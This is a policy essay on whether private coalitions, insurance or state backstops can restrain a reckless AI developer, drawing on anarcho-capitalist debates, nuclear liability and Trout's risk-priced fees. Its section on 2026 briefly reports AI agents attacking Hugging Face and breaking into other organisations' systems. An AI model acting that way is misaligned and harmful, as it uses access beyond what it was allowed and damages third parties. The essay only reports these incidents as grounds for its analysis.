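| Customers stop buying | The customers who leave | Customers who keep the better service | One customer in eight |
| Cloud companies stop selling | The companies | The last one still selling | All five |
| A sole chip supplier stops selling | The supplier | Nobody, unless a rival appears | One company |
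| Investors stay away | Those who give up the return | Those who invest on better terms | Most large investors |
| Insurers withdraw | The insurers, slightly | Any insurer that still sells cover | All insurers, and customers who insist on cover |
| Protection firms use force | Their paying clients | Clients who leave for a neutral firm | Enough firms to outfight the developer and its defenders |

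### Cowen's warning about networks

The sanctions most likely to work need a group that can punish members who don't go along with them. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks such a group would itself be dangerous. He first made the argument in *Law as a Public Good* (1992), and *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (Caplan, 1993) explains it with credit cards. Supermarkets can ignore one another, but the banks that issue Visa cards compete for customers while depending on a common system. Cowen calls this a *network industry*. Cartels usually fail because a member secretly cuts its prices or a newcomer undercuts them all, but a network can expel that member and refuse to admit the newcomer.

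Protection firms form a network because they have to settle disputes with one another, and nobody wants a firm whose decisions other firms ignore. Cowen concludes that if the firms can shut out outlaws, they can also shut out competitors, and may eventually divide up the territory and start collecting taxes. He argues that the firms have either both abilities or neither, writing, "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly."

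Friedman replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). As Cowen reports his view, nobody has to punish an outlaw firm, because a firm that settles its conflicts by violence will lose its customers to better firms. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen asks why customers would leave a firm that promised never to hand them over for trial, however guilty they were, since some people would pay well for that promise. He too thinks outlaw firms would fail, but only because other firms refused to deal with them or used force against them.

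A reckless AI developer would be an ideal client for the firm Cowen describes, because it can afford high fees and, unlike a gang of thieves, has millions of satisfied customers. If market pressure alone doesn't drive the developer's protection firm out of business, the other protection firms will have to act together.

Friedman also answers that there would be thousands of firms, too many to conspire. Cowen replies that America already has a great many police forces and local governments, and they cooperate anyway. He looks instead at how many independent bodies can make a final decision. He adds that firms too numerous to form a cartel would also be too numerous to punish renegades.

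### Boycotts that enforce themselves

Caplan replies to Cowen that some boycotts need no enforcement. People avoid a known cheat for their own sake, which he calls a *self-interested* boycott. An *altruistic* boycott helps others at the boycotter's expense, such as refusing to deal with stingy people, since stinginess doesn't make someone a worse customer. Punishing a firm for undercutting a cartel is also altruistic, because the punisher gives up a profitable deal for the good of the industry. So firms could shun violent outlaws even if they couldn't run a cartel.

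Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, develop this into a distinction between cooperation that enforces itself and cooperation that doesn't. They also argue from the history of real networks, such as the Suffolk system, a banking club run by the Suffolk Bank of Boston. Some members found its rules too strict and its managers high-handed, so they founded a rival, which opened in 1858 and drew many of the Suffolk's clients.

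This is a good reply to Cowen, but it also suggests that the fifth developer would be hard to restrain. A person who deals with a violent firm may be killed, whereas a reckless AI developer's customers are in hardly more danger than anyone else. Boycotting the refuser is therefore altruistic in Caplan's sense, and if he is right, the boycott is about as fragile as a cartel. In the Suffolk system, banks could leave a club they found domineering, but a developer that dislikes a club's safety rules could leave just as easily and help to start a laxer one.

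Caplan thinks conscience may make up some of the difference. People often give generously to charity in private life while running their businesses for profit, so they might support a good cause without joining a cartel. He also doubts that most businessmen would kill or steal for more money. A developer's engineers might refuse to work on a project that frightened them. But conscience may restrain its suppliers less, because they would be acting as businesses and selling a chip doesn't feel like killing anyone.

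Caplan also expects networks to be weak because most crime is local. Twenty protection firms in Los Angeles would have a lot to settle with one another and very little to settle with firms in Boston. He imagines perhaps 10 to 30 loose networks connected by separate agreements, none able to control the others. But an AI catastrophe could hurt the clients of every firm in every city. If the firms tried to deal with that danger through one network, it would have to be much wider than those Caplan expects, and the fact that most crime is local would no longer keep it weak.

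### Able, Baker and Young Guns

Cowen and Sutter accept that a cartel needs more organisation than a system of arbitration, but they deny that arbitration is as easy to arrange as a rule that everyone drives on the right. In their example, a client of one protection firm, Able, accuses a client of another, Baker. Each firm can stand its ground or back down. A fight is the worst result for both, and each would most like to stand its ground while the other backs down. So there are two stable outcomes, and in one of them the victim's firm backs down. The outcome may depend on which firm is stronger, and a firm that keeps backing down will lose its customers.

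If Able represents the people at risk and Baker represents the developer who refuses, Able looks likely to give way, because each of its clients has $30 a year at stake and Baker's client has $500 million.

An arbitrator could get both firms to accept the fairer outcome, but the firms would need to choose the arbitrator, agree on the rules and deal with anyone who ignored a ruling. Cowen and Sutter argue that firms organised well enough to do this could also keep out a newcomer, which they call Young Guns. Members of the network would refuse to arbitrate with Young Guns, so it would have to fight every dispute or keep giving in. A member that secretly dealt with Young Guns would risk expulsion. The network could also stop hiring any arbitrator who served outsiders, and arbitrators are easier to monitor than secret price cuts.

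The network could change its members' laws by the same means. In one of Cowen and Sutter's examples, most firms prohibit drugs and one allows them. If a two-thirds vote is enough to expel a member, the majority can make that firm prohibit drugs too. Cowen and Sutter intend this as a warning, but a network could also stop the fifth developer this way, by threatening to expel whichever firm protected the developer unless that firm accepted the safety rule.

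They have some evidence that networks go wrong in this way. Guilds formed to protect merchants often went on to keep out new ones. American colleges set up what became the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to make football less violent. It later limited what players could receive to tuition, room and board, although college sport earns a fortune, and in 1952 it approved punishments for colleges that paid them more. No rival association has broken its hold. The case is uncomfortable for private AI safety because the association also began by writing safety rules. They admit that their account of how a network might go on from there to collect taxes is more speculative.

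### When the enforcer resembles a state

Nozick expected one firm, or one alliance of firms, to become dominant even if nobody conspired. In Mack's account of how this happens, people want to settle their quarrels peacefully and cheaply, which is easiest when both sides have the same firm, so each new client makes the largest firm more attractive to the next. Once it dominates, it can insist on inspecting the remaining firms' methods and forbid any it considers too risky, if it compensates them. The others have the same right to inspect the dominant firm but aren't strong enough to exercise it, so Nozick calls the result a monopoly in fact and not by right.

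A dominant firm could deal with the fifth developer quite easily by demanding to inspect the company and requiring the precaution. But Nozick's minimal state sells its services and does not tax, so a newcomer like Murphy's Moocher Insurance could undercut it by paying nothing towards the precaution. To keep its clients, the dominant firm would have to declare the newcomer unreliable or make it contribute, and the clients would then be paying something very like a tax.

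Mack asks what would restrain such a firm. It would have a board of directors and a chief executive, but no constitution or separation of powers. Competitors would be less able to restrain it than an ordinary business, because it would decide whether they were fit to operate.

Private enforcement therefore faces a dilemma. To stop a determined developer, a coalition has to include nearly every firm that could help the developer, punish members who defect, and decide which projects are too dangerous. It also has to last as long as the danger does. Such a coalition might still not be a government by Friedman's definition, but the distinction would make little practical difference to a company that no one would trade with. A weaker coalition would leave the developer free to continue, and most of the danger would remain.

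The dilemma has an exception. A coalition of a few chip suppliers could stop a developer without police or prisons, and its power would extend only to companies that need a great many chips. That makes it much less frightening than a private state. But it would still decide who could build advanced AI, and nobody outside it could make it use that power for safety instead of profit.

Hanson tried to avoid a similar choice in *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000). He agrees with Friedman that customers would probably desert outlaw firms and with Caplan that the networks might be weak, but he thinks even a small chance of severe collusion is enough to put most people off. He therefore proposes that private firms choose, judge and enforce the law, while a central government prevents them from colluding against the public. The government would also handle defence against invasion, which he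 thinks is especially hard to provide privately. He hopes public opinion would keep it from doing more.

This is a sensible way to guard against a cartel, but it makes a developer who refuses harder to stop. Antitrust authorities exist to prevent arrangements like every cloud company agreeing to refuse one customer. The authority could exempt boycotts of dangerous developers, but it would then have to decide which developers were dangerous. Hanson's central government might instead treat an AI catastrophe as it would an invasion and deal with the developer itself. Either way, government would take over the most important part of enforcement from private firms.

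### Outlaws in medieval Iceland

Medieval Iceland is the best-documented case of private enforcement against someone who refused to obey a court. Friedman describes how it worked. Suppose a man cuts wood in his neighbour's forest and the court orders him to pay ten ounces of silver. If he ignores the verdict, the court declares him an outlaw. He has a few weeks to leave the country, and after that his neighbour may legally kill him. Friends who defend him are also breaking the law. If they kill anyone, they owe compensation to the victim's family, and if they don't pay, the family joins the coalition against the outlaw. That coalition therefore tends to grow, as long as no faction has close to half the country's fighters.

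The Icelanders also penalised secrecy. A man who killed someone was supposed to tell the nearest neighbour immediately. If he tried to hide the killing, he was considered a murderer, which was shameful, and he lost any defence he might have had, such as self-defence. Arbitrators could apply the same principle to AI developers, who would keep their usual defences if they reported an incident immediately and lose them all if they concealed it. This would help only with incidents that eventually came to light.

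In other ways Iceland makes a poor model for stopping the fifth developer. It had a single legislature and one system of courts, and everyone had to be attached to a chieftain to take part in the legal system. Friedman considers this the major difference from his proposal. An outlaw in Iceland was an outlaw across the whole island, but a developer outlawed by one of several competing courts could remain a client in good standing of another. The Icelandic coalition also grew because people had already lost relatives. A coalition against a developer would have no bereaved families to draw on before a catastrophe, and perhaps too few afterwards.

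The system broke down after some fifty years of fighting, and in 1262 and 1263 the Icelanders asked the king of Norway to take over. Friedman isn't sure why it failed. Wealth and power may have become too concentrated, people may have come to accept the idea of monarchy, or the king may have upset the balance by backing one side and then another. The possible role of concentrated wealth is worrying because a few companies are now worth hundreds of billions of dollars each.

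Geloso and Leeson, in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, compare medieval Iceland with parts of Europe that had governments. They use people's heights, wages and population growth, and find no sign that life was better under a state. They call the data sparse and crude, and one of their Icelandic samples consists of six skeletons. The result is a reasonable reply to the claim that private law must have made Iceland miserable, but it can't show how such a society would cope with a rare disaster. If Iceland had faced a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe every year and done nothing about it, it would still have had about a 74 percent chance of getting through 300 years unharmed.

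### What developers did in 2026

A developer that nobody can force to stop might still stop voluntarily. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its best-known promise to do so, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because if one of the four careful developers in the example shut down completely, the total risk would fall only from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000, and the fifth developer might pick up its customers. But it also shows that a promise offers little protection when the company that made it can rewrite it. A contract that let customers or rivals sue would have been much harder to drop.

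Companies did pause on their own later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October because of internal safety test results.

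These decisions were presumably expensive, and they count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. Shelving a model before release is the most impressive, because the company acted on a test result and didn't wait for the model to hurt anyone. However, the pauses followed incidents that investigators had traced to the companies, which gave both firms strong reasons of their own to act. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and rivals didn't have to wait. 9to5Google reported that Google unveiled a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September announcement.

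In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow its example. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and neither company promised to slow down alone. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Because the protection depends on the least restrained developer, one large company's reluctance could be enough to defeat the plan.

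On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord went further than Amodei's essay in one respect, because Meta signed it. But it took a government to bring the companies together, and NDTV Profit notes that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It is too recent to know whether the companies will keep to it. Nvidia could put real pressure on a developer by refusing to sell it chips, but the reported terms concern how each company runs itself and don't commit Nvidia to refuse anyone.

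## Private provision with a public backstop

Private firms have trouble stopping the reckless fifth developer because each needs the others to cooperate. A state can order the developer to take the precaution and fine it or shut it down if it refuses. CSIS mentions that the Trump administration has already used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A *public backstop* is a state's commitment to compel, insure or pay where private arrangements stop. The state can leave most of the daily work to private insurers and inspectors, so it has to decide which parts they would do too badly on their own.

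### Shavell's four questions

A state can make people pay for harm after it happens, or set safety rules beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares these methods by asking who knows more about the danger, whether the person responsible could pay, whether he might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. The answers for an AI catastrophe differ from those for an ordinary accident:

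| | A self-driving car hits a cyclist | An AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the danger? | The manufacturer | Probably the developer, though nobody knows it well |
| Could the company pay? | Almost certainly | No |
| Might it escape a lawsuit? | Rarely | Quite possibly |
| Which method is cheaper to run? | Lawsuits, because courts act only after a crash | Lawsuits, but rules for five developers also cost little |

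A developer's inability to pay and its chance of escaping a lawsuit are both reasons to prefer rules over liability. The hypothetical developer could pay for only a twentieth of the harm and might never be sued. But an inspector can check now whether it has taken the precaution, even if it owns little and a catastrophe would be hard to trace.

The developer knows more about the system than officials do, because it built the system and has tested it more than anyone else. This supports relying on liability only if liability gives the developer a reason to use what it knows. A company that would have to spend $500 million to save $50 million a year may understand the danger perfectly and still do nothing. Officials can also obtain the developer's knowledge, for example through compulsory audits.

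The cost of a supervising agency would matter little if it greatly reduced the risk, even though inspectors must be paid every year and courts have nothing to do until somebody is hurt. Suppose an agency spent $200 million a year supervising the five developers, which together pose a risk of 10 in 1,000. If it got all of them to halve their risks, they would spend $2.5 billion a year on precautions and the public would gain $10 billion.

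Shavell concludes that societies have mostly chosen sensibly by leaving typical accidents to lawsuits and directly constraining activities that seriously threaten health or the environment. By his test, an AI catastrophe is among the dangers that need rules.

Shavell (1984) compares regulation and liability mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Regulation is imperfect because the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each party is, and liability is too weak when parties may escape a lawsuit or fail to pay. He finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

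Suppose a second precaution costs each developer $1.5 billion a year and would halve its remaining risk. It would be worth $3 billion a year at the fifth developer but only $500 million at each of the four careful ones. Officials who can't tell them apart should not order it for everyone, because the five would spend $7.5 billion a year to save $5 billion. If the fifth developer expected to pay for all the harm it might do, it would take the precaution without being ordered to. But if it owns $100 billion, the precaution would reduce its expected liability by at most $150 million a year. Liability therefore isn't enough, and the state needs another way to make the most dangerous developer do more than the rest.

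### How nuclear operators share the bill

American nuclear power is the usual model for a mixed scheme. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry can owe the public after an accident and divides the bill into layers. The amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*, and from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act*:

- The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
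- If the damage is greater, every operator in the country pays up to $158 million for each of its reactors. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million.
- The industry's liability ends when these two layers run out, at a little over $16 billion.

According to the Congressional Research Service, victims of a very large accident would receive payments above the limit only if Congress approved them, and the act names no source for the money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an industry report on AI insurance, therefore overstates the government's commitment when it describes the government as a third layer that covers the rest.

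The first layer probably makes plants safer. Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers, which provides it, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on its findings. The second layer is less useful. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) objects that pooling gives an operator no reason to consider the particular dangers of its own plant. An operator with one reactor pays the same $165.9 million, about 1 percent of the pool, whoever causes the accident. It still has a reason to support the operators' joint inspections, but the cap leaves the largest losses to victims or taxpayers.

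CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI. The nonprofit Fathom, the source of California's verification bill, sponsored the research. CSIS cites a sketch with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose the five developers each owe up to $4 billion to a $20 billion pool. In the $2 trillion catastrophe, the private cover and the pool together would pay for about 1 percent of the harm. If the hypothetical developer's liability were capped at its share of the pool, the precaution would save it about $2 million a year, compared with $50 million if it could lose everything it owned.

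A backstop like this would make the developer less careful unless the state asked for something in return. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests security requirements, transparency and contributions to the cost. The state could also require the precaution. That requirement would make the public safer, while the insurance would help pay victims if the requirement failed.

A public backstop could increase the total risk from AI even if it never had to pay, because developers and insurers will act on the promise before anyone makes a claim. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if private insurers could cover the losses themselves. But CSIS also hopes that better insurance will speed up the use of AI, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits Price-Anderson with helping the nuclear industry to grow. If a backstop halved each developer's risk but increased the number of equally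 risky developers from five to twelve, the total risk would rise by a fifth.

### Terrorism insurance

Congress created a second kind of backstop in 2002, after insurers cut back their terrorism cover. Under terms Congress set in 2019, the scheme pays only if certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a year. Each insurer first covers its own losses up to a deductible of 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The federal government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that deductible.

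For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums has a deductible of $200 million. If it loses $1.2 billion, it pays the deductible and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $400 million. The government pays the other $800 million. If better security at the insured buildings had reduced the loss by $100 million, the insurer would have saved only $20 million.

The government doesn't charge insurers in advance for this protection, though it can later recover some of its payments through surcharges on policyholders. CSIS cites industry criticism that the scheme works as a subsidy and has created moral hazard. The scheme keeps insurance available and spreads losses, but it does little to make insurers prevent them.

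The scheme contains a useful idea for harms that are hard to trace. The Treasury secretary certifies that an event was terrorism, so insurers don't have to wait for a court to convict the attackers. An official could likewise certify that AI had caused a disaster before anyone knew whose system was responsible. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. Victims could then receive money even if no one had identified the developer responsible, but that developer might still pay nothing.

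### Trout's fee for dangerous training

Governments already indemnify some companies directly, promising to pay their liabilities. The Department of Energy must include such a promise in every contract that carries a risk of nuclear liability (Department of Energy, 2025). Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory version for AI, in which developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size and the government would cover disasters that private insurers could not.

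The fee would reflect the danger, much like Soares's payment to everyone at risk. The developer in the example would have the same reason to take the precaution, because doing so would cut its yearly charge from $2 billion to $1 billion. Nobody would have to trace the harm, or send $10 each to 200 million people, because the developer would pay one government in advance. Trout hopes to address even human extinction this way. The government could not pay anyone afterwards, but the fee would still discourage developers from taking the risk.

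Somebody has to estimate the risk. A government agency would decide how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability. Trout would pay the experts by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns more if it turns out to be commoner than the group predicted. In simplified form,

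score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share).

Suppose the survey asks whether a system has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. On average the experts predict that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. Those who said yes score ln(40/25) = 0.47, and those who said no score ln(60/75) = −0.22. The minority scores higher because more experts shared its view than the group predicted. An expert who privately thinks the danger is high will tend to assume that others have seen the same evidence, so he expects his honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Honesty is his best strategy if he believes enough of the others are honest too.

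Developers have a reason to say their systems are safe. Trout would either pay them so much for informative answers that lying would cost them more than it saved, or ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee. In the second case, each developer could raise its rivals' fees by describing the dangers truthfully, but they would all save money by agreeing to keep quiet. He would therefore fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure most of the experts were independent. Developers could also report what their private information implied about the risk without revealing the information itself.

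The survey need not be very accurate. If the experts put the hypothetical developer's risk at half its true level, the precaution would still cut the developer's fee by $500 million and just pay for itself. But the method rewards surprising agreement, so it will pay experts who share the same mistake, and nobody can check their answers against a record of AI catastrophes.

Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He criticises the government's old fees for nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A fee that depended only on computing power would have the same fault. To avoid it, the survey would have to cover each developer's precautions, which is harder than covering computing power.

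Another objection is that charges leave developers with less money for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another company's AI. It finds that making the AI provider liable directly encourages spending on safety, but also lowers everyone's profits and so reduces what they can spend. Either effect can be larger, and the provider may pass its costs on through higher prices. The objection is stronger against a flat fee than against one that falls when a developer takes more care.

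### Matching money for safety research

Trout would return some of the fees to developers as funding for safety research. Because each developer would prefer its rivals to pay for published research, he recommends *quadratic financing*, in which developers give to the projects they find useful and the government adds to their gifts by a formula. If the gifts are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

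(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives (5 × √1)² = $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million and the others give nothing, the government adds nothing.

Suppose each of the five developers would get a fifth of the benefit from a research project. Without matching, a developer that gives an extra dollar gets only a fifth of the benefit from that dollar. With matching, when all five give equally, a small extra gift from one of them raises the project's funding by about five times the gift. A fifth of the benefit from $5 is worth as much to the developer as the whole benefit from $1, so the free-rider problem disappears.

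The formula is vulnerable to fraud, because a developer could collect the full $20 million in matching money by disguising a $5 million gift as five gifts of $1 million. The government could probably catch this, since there are only a few large developers. A more serious limit is that developers would choose the projects, and they would favour research that lowers their fees. That research is useful to the public only if the survey covers the right dangers. Trout accepts that the survey method and the matching formula need more testing.

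### Broad and narrow insurance mandates

A state that doesn't want to insure developers itself can make them buy private insurance. Trout compares a mandate he thinks would fail with one he thinks would work:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover? | Many developers and deployers | The few leading developers |
| Which harms? | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
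| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| May insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| May a developer use its own captive insurer? | Yes | No |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for many small customers, learn from their claims, and exclude the worst dangers from coverage. The largest companies would insure themselves through their own captive insurers. A state could then announce that AI developers were insured even though nobody had examined the risk of a catastrophe.

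The narrow mandate would force someone to examine the risk. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual and to threaten them with a *joint underwriting association*, in which the state makes insurers cover the risk together. The association would charge developers more than a mutual, which returns its surplus to its members. Either body would probably have a monopoly, which Trout sees as an advantage because a monopolist keeps the benefit of its safety research.

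Even the narrow mandate gives insurers little reason to demand expensive precautions. With $2 billion of cover, the hypothetical precaution would reduce the insurer's expected claims by $1 million a year. High premiums would help somewhat. If the insurer charged 8 percent of the cover, or $160 million a year, a developer that earned a 50 percent discount would save $80 million a year. That could pay for serious testing and monitoring, but not for a $500 million precaution.

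In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout argues that larger liabilities might not add much. He thinks developers facing a cap far above $200 billion would run out of useful precautions to take and would do less instead. This may be true while safety research is immature. But if a developer cannot make a dangerous system safe, doing less with it would be a good result.

Some public schemes give companies no incentive to take care. Trout's example is the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. A careless company pays the same rate as a careful one, so he thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

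| Scheme | Effect on care | Who bears the largest losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson layers | Some, mostly through inspections | Victims, unless Congress votes to pay |
| Terrorism insurance | Weak | Mostly taxpayers, who may recover part from policyholders |
| Fund with a fixed tax | None | The industry until the fund runs out |
| Indemnity with risk-priced fees | Strong if fees reflect precautions | Taxpayers, who collect the fees beforehand |
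| Broad insurance mandate | Little for catastrophes | Victims |
| Narrow insurance mandate | Useful for cheap precautions | Victims, above the limit |

### The case against the state

David Friedman argues that limited governments tend to grow and that constitutions restrain them only a little and only for a time. The history of the nuclear scheme gives his argument some support. Trout wants AI indemnity to have an expiry date so that it doesn't outlive its purpose, and he cites Price-Anderson as a precedent. But Congress passed that act in 1957 to help a new industry get started, and has extended it several times since. The 2024 extension moved the expiry date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

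Officials may also come to serve the companies they supervise, because those companies watch them far more closely than the public does. Economists call this *regulatory capture*. In a 2005 Econlib discussion of nuclear liability, one economist thought an agency could probably balance safety against cost better than the courts. Another, Lynne Kiesling, doubted that a central authority under political and economic pressure could assess the risks. Trout concedes that nearly all the relevant expertise on AI is in the industry, so an agency would have to hire from the companies it regulates or trust what they tell it.

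Critics also call liability caps subsidies. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that private investors can generally pick worthwhile projects if they face the full consequences of their choices. A cap shields them from some of those consequences. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* replies that Price-Anderson has cost taxpayers very little, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the government has made a modest profit. This is weak evidence, because a scheme that collects small fees and has not yet faced its worst case will look profitable whether or not the fees are high enough.

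The size of the subsidy depends on what the developer could have paid without the cap. A law capping the invented developer's liability at $16 billion would save it $84 million a year in expected losses, because it could pay at most $100 billion without the cap. The cap would leave $1.984 trillion of the harm unpaid, or nearly $2 billion a year in expected losses, but the developer would have avoided paying $1.9 billion of that annual amount even without a cap. Trout would set the cap well above what developers own and require them to insure up to it, which would increase what they stand to lose.

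The most serious objection is that states may want the dangerous technology. CSIS reports that four Chinese ministries are expanding AI insurance to speed up the spread of AI, and it urges Washington to treat insurance as part of its competition with China. A government competing over AI has reason to set low fees and accept optimistic estimates of risk. States may also cause the catastrophe themselves. Tran gives the example of military AI systems that start or escalate a conflict, in which case the government responsible would be the developer, the regulator and the insurer.

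### What the objections leave standing

These objections count heavily against caps, cheap indemnities and any scheme meant mainly to help an industry grow, but less against a simple order to take a known precaution. An official who orders the $500 million precaution does not need to understand AI as well as the developer, because the precaution would be worth its cost even if the official had overestimated its benefits by a factor of two.

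Removing the official backstop would leave the unofficial one in place. Trout points out that no government can credibly promise to refuse help to the victims of a major disaster or to let a vital industry collapse. Developers can already count on some of that help for free, and a fee would at least charge them for it. A market anarchist can answer that nobody would expect a rescue if there were no government, but then a private coalition would have to be strong enough to stop the fifth developer. That coalition could also grow, fall under the influence of rich companies and misjudge the danger, and nobody could vote it out.

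Friedman himself would keep a tax-funded army if private defence failed, and protection from an AI catastrophe seems a strong candidate for a similar public backstop. His warning about the growth of government is still a good reason to give the state a narrow task, such as requiring specific precautions from a few developers.

Public and private supervision can also strengthen each other. Trout notes that the threat of government intervention can make an industry supervise itself more seriously, and that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby for a law requiring it, as they did with airbags. CSIS proposes that the state collect reports of AI incidents and that insurers use them to set prices. It bases this on America's aviation reporting system, which gives people who report a near miss some protection from penalties and receives tens of thousands of reports a year from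 pilots and controllers. CSIS thinks AI reports would rarely help attackers. That is reasonable for a chatbot that invents a medical code, but less so for the Medicare breach, where a public report could have exposed a weakness that officials had not yet fixed.

### When the harm crosses a border

A state can easily inspect a developer on its own territory, but it may not care enough about the people the developer endangers abroad. Suppose only 40 million of the 200 million people at risk live in the developer's country. The precaution is worth $200 million a year to those 40 million and costs $500 million, so a government that considered only its own citizens would not require it.

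The other 160 million people gain $800 million a year from the precaution, but their governments have no inspectors in the developer's offices. These governments can bar the developer from selling to their citizens, but that puts little pressure on a developer with few customers there. They could also pay for the precaution. If eight governments each represented 20 million of these people, each would gain $100 million a year and would owe $62.5 million if they split the cost equally. Each would still prefer the others to pay, and if three stayed out, the other five would only break even.

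Victims who go to court can also face disputes over which country's courts should hear the case and whose law applies. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but his case raised both questions even though it involved only one identifiable victim and one company. Tran argues that a catastrophe would exceed any single state's capacity to regulate, judge or compensate, and that rivalry over AI makes it hard for states to agree on a common scheme.

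A developer might also move to a country that charges no fee. The hypothetical developer would save $1.5 billion a year by doing so, because it would avoid Trout's $1 billion fee and could drop the $500 million precaution. A government that wanted an AI industry might welcome it. The government it left could tax the company's sales or deny it chips, but would need help from the countries that make and buy the chips.

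Existing international arrangements are small compared with these dangers. Tran cites the nuclear liability conventions as a possible model for AI. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, an international convention would add about $57 million to the funds available after a nuclear accident in the United States, which is less than 0.5 percent of what American operators would already have to pay.
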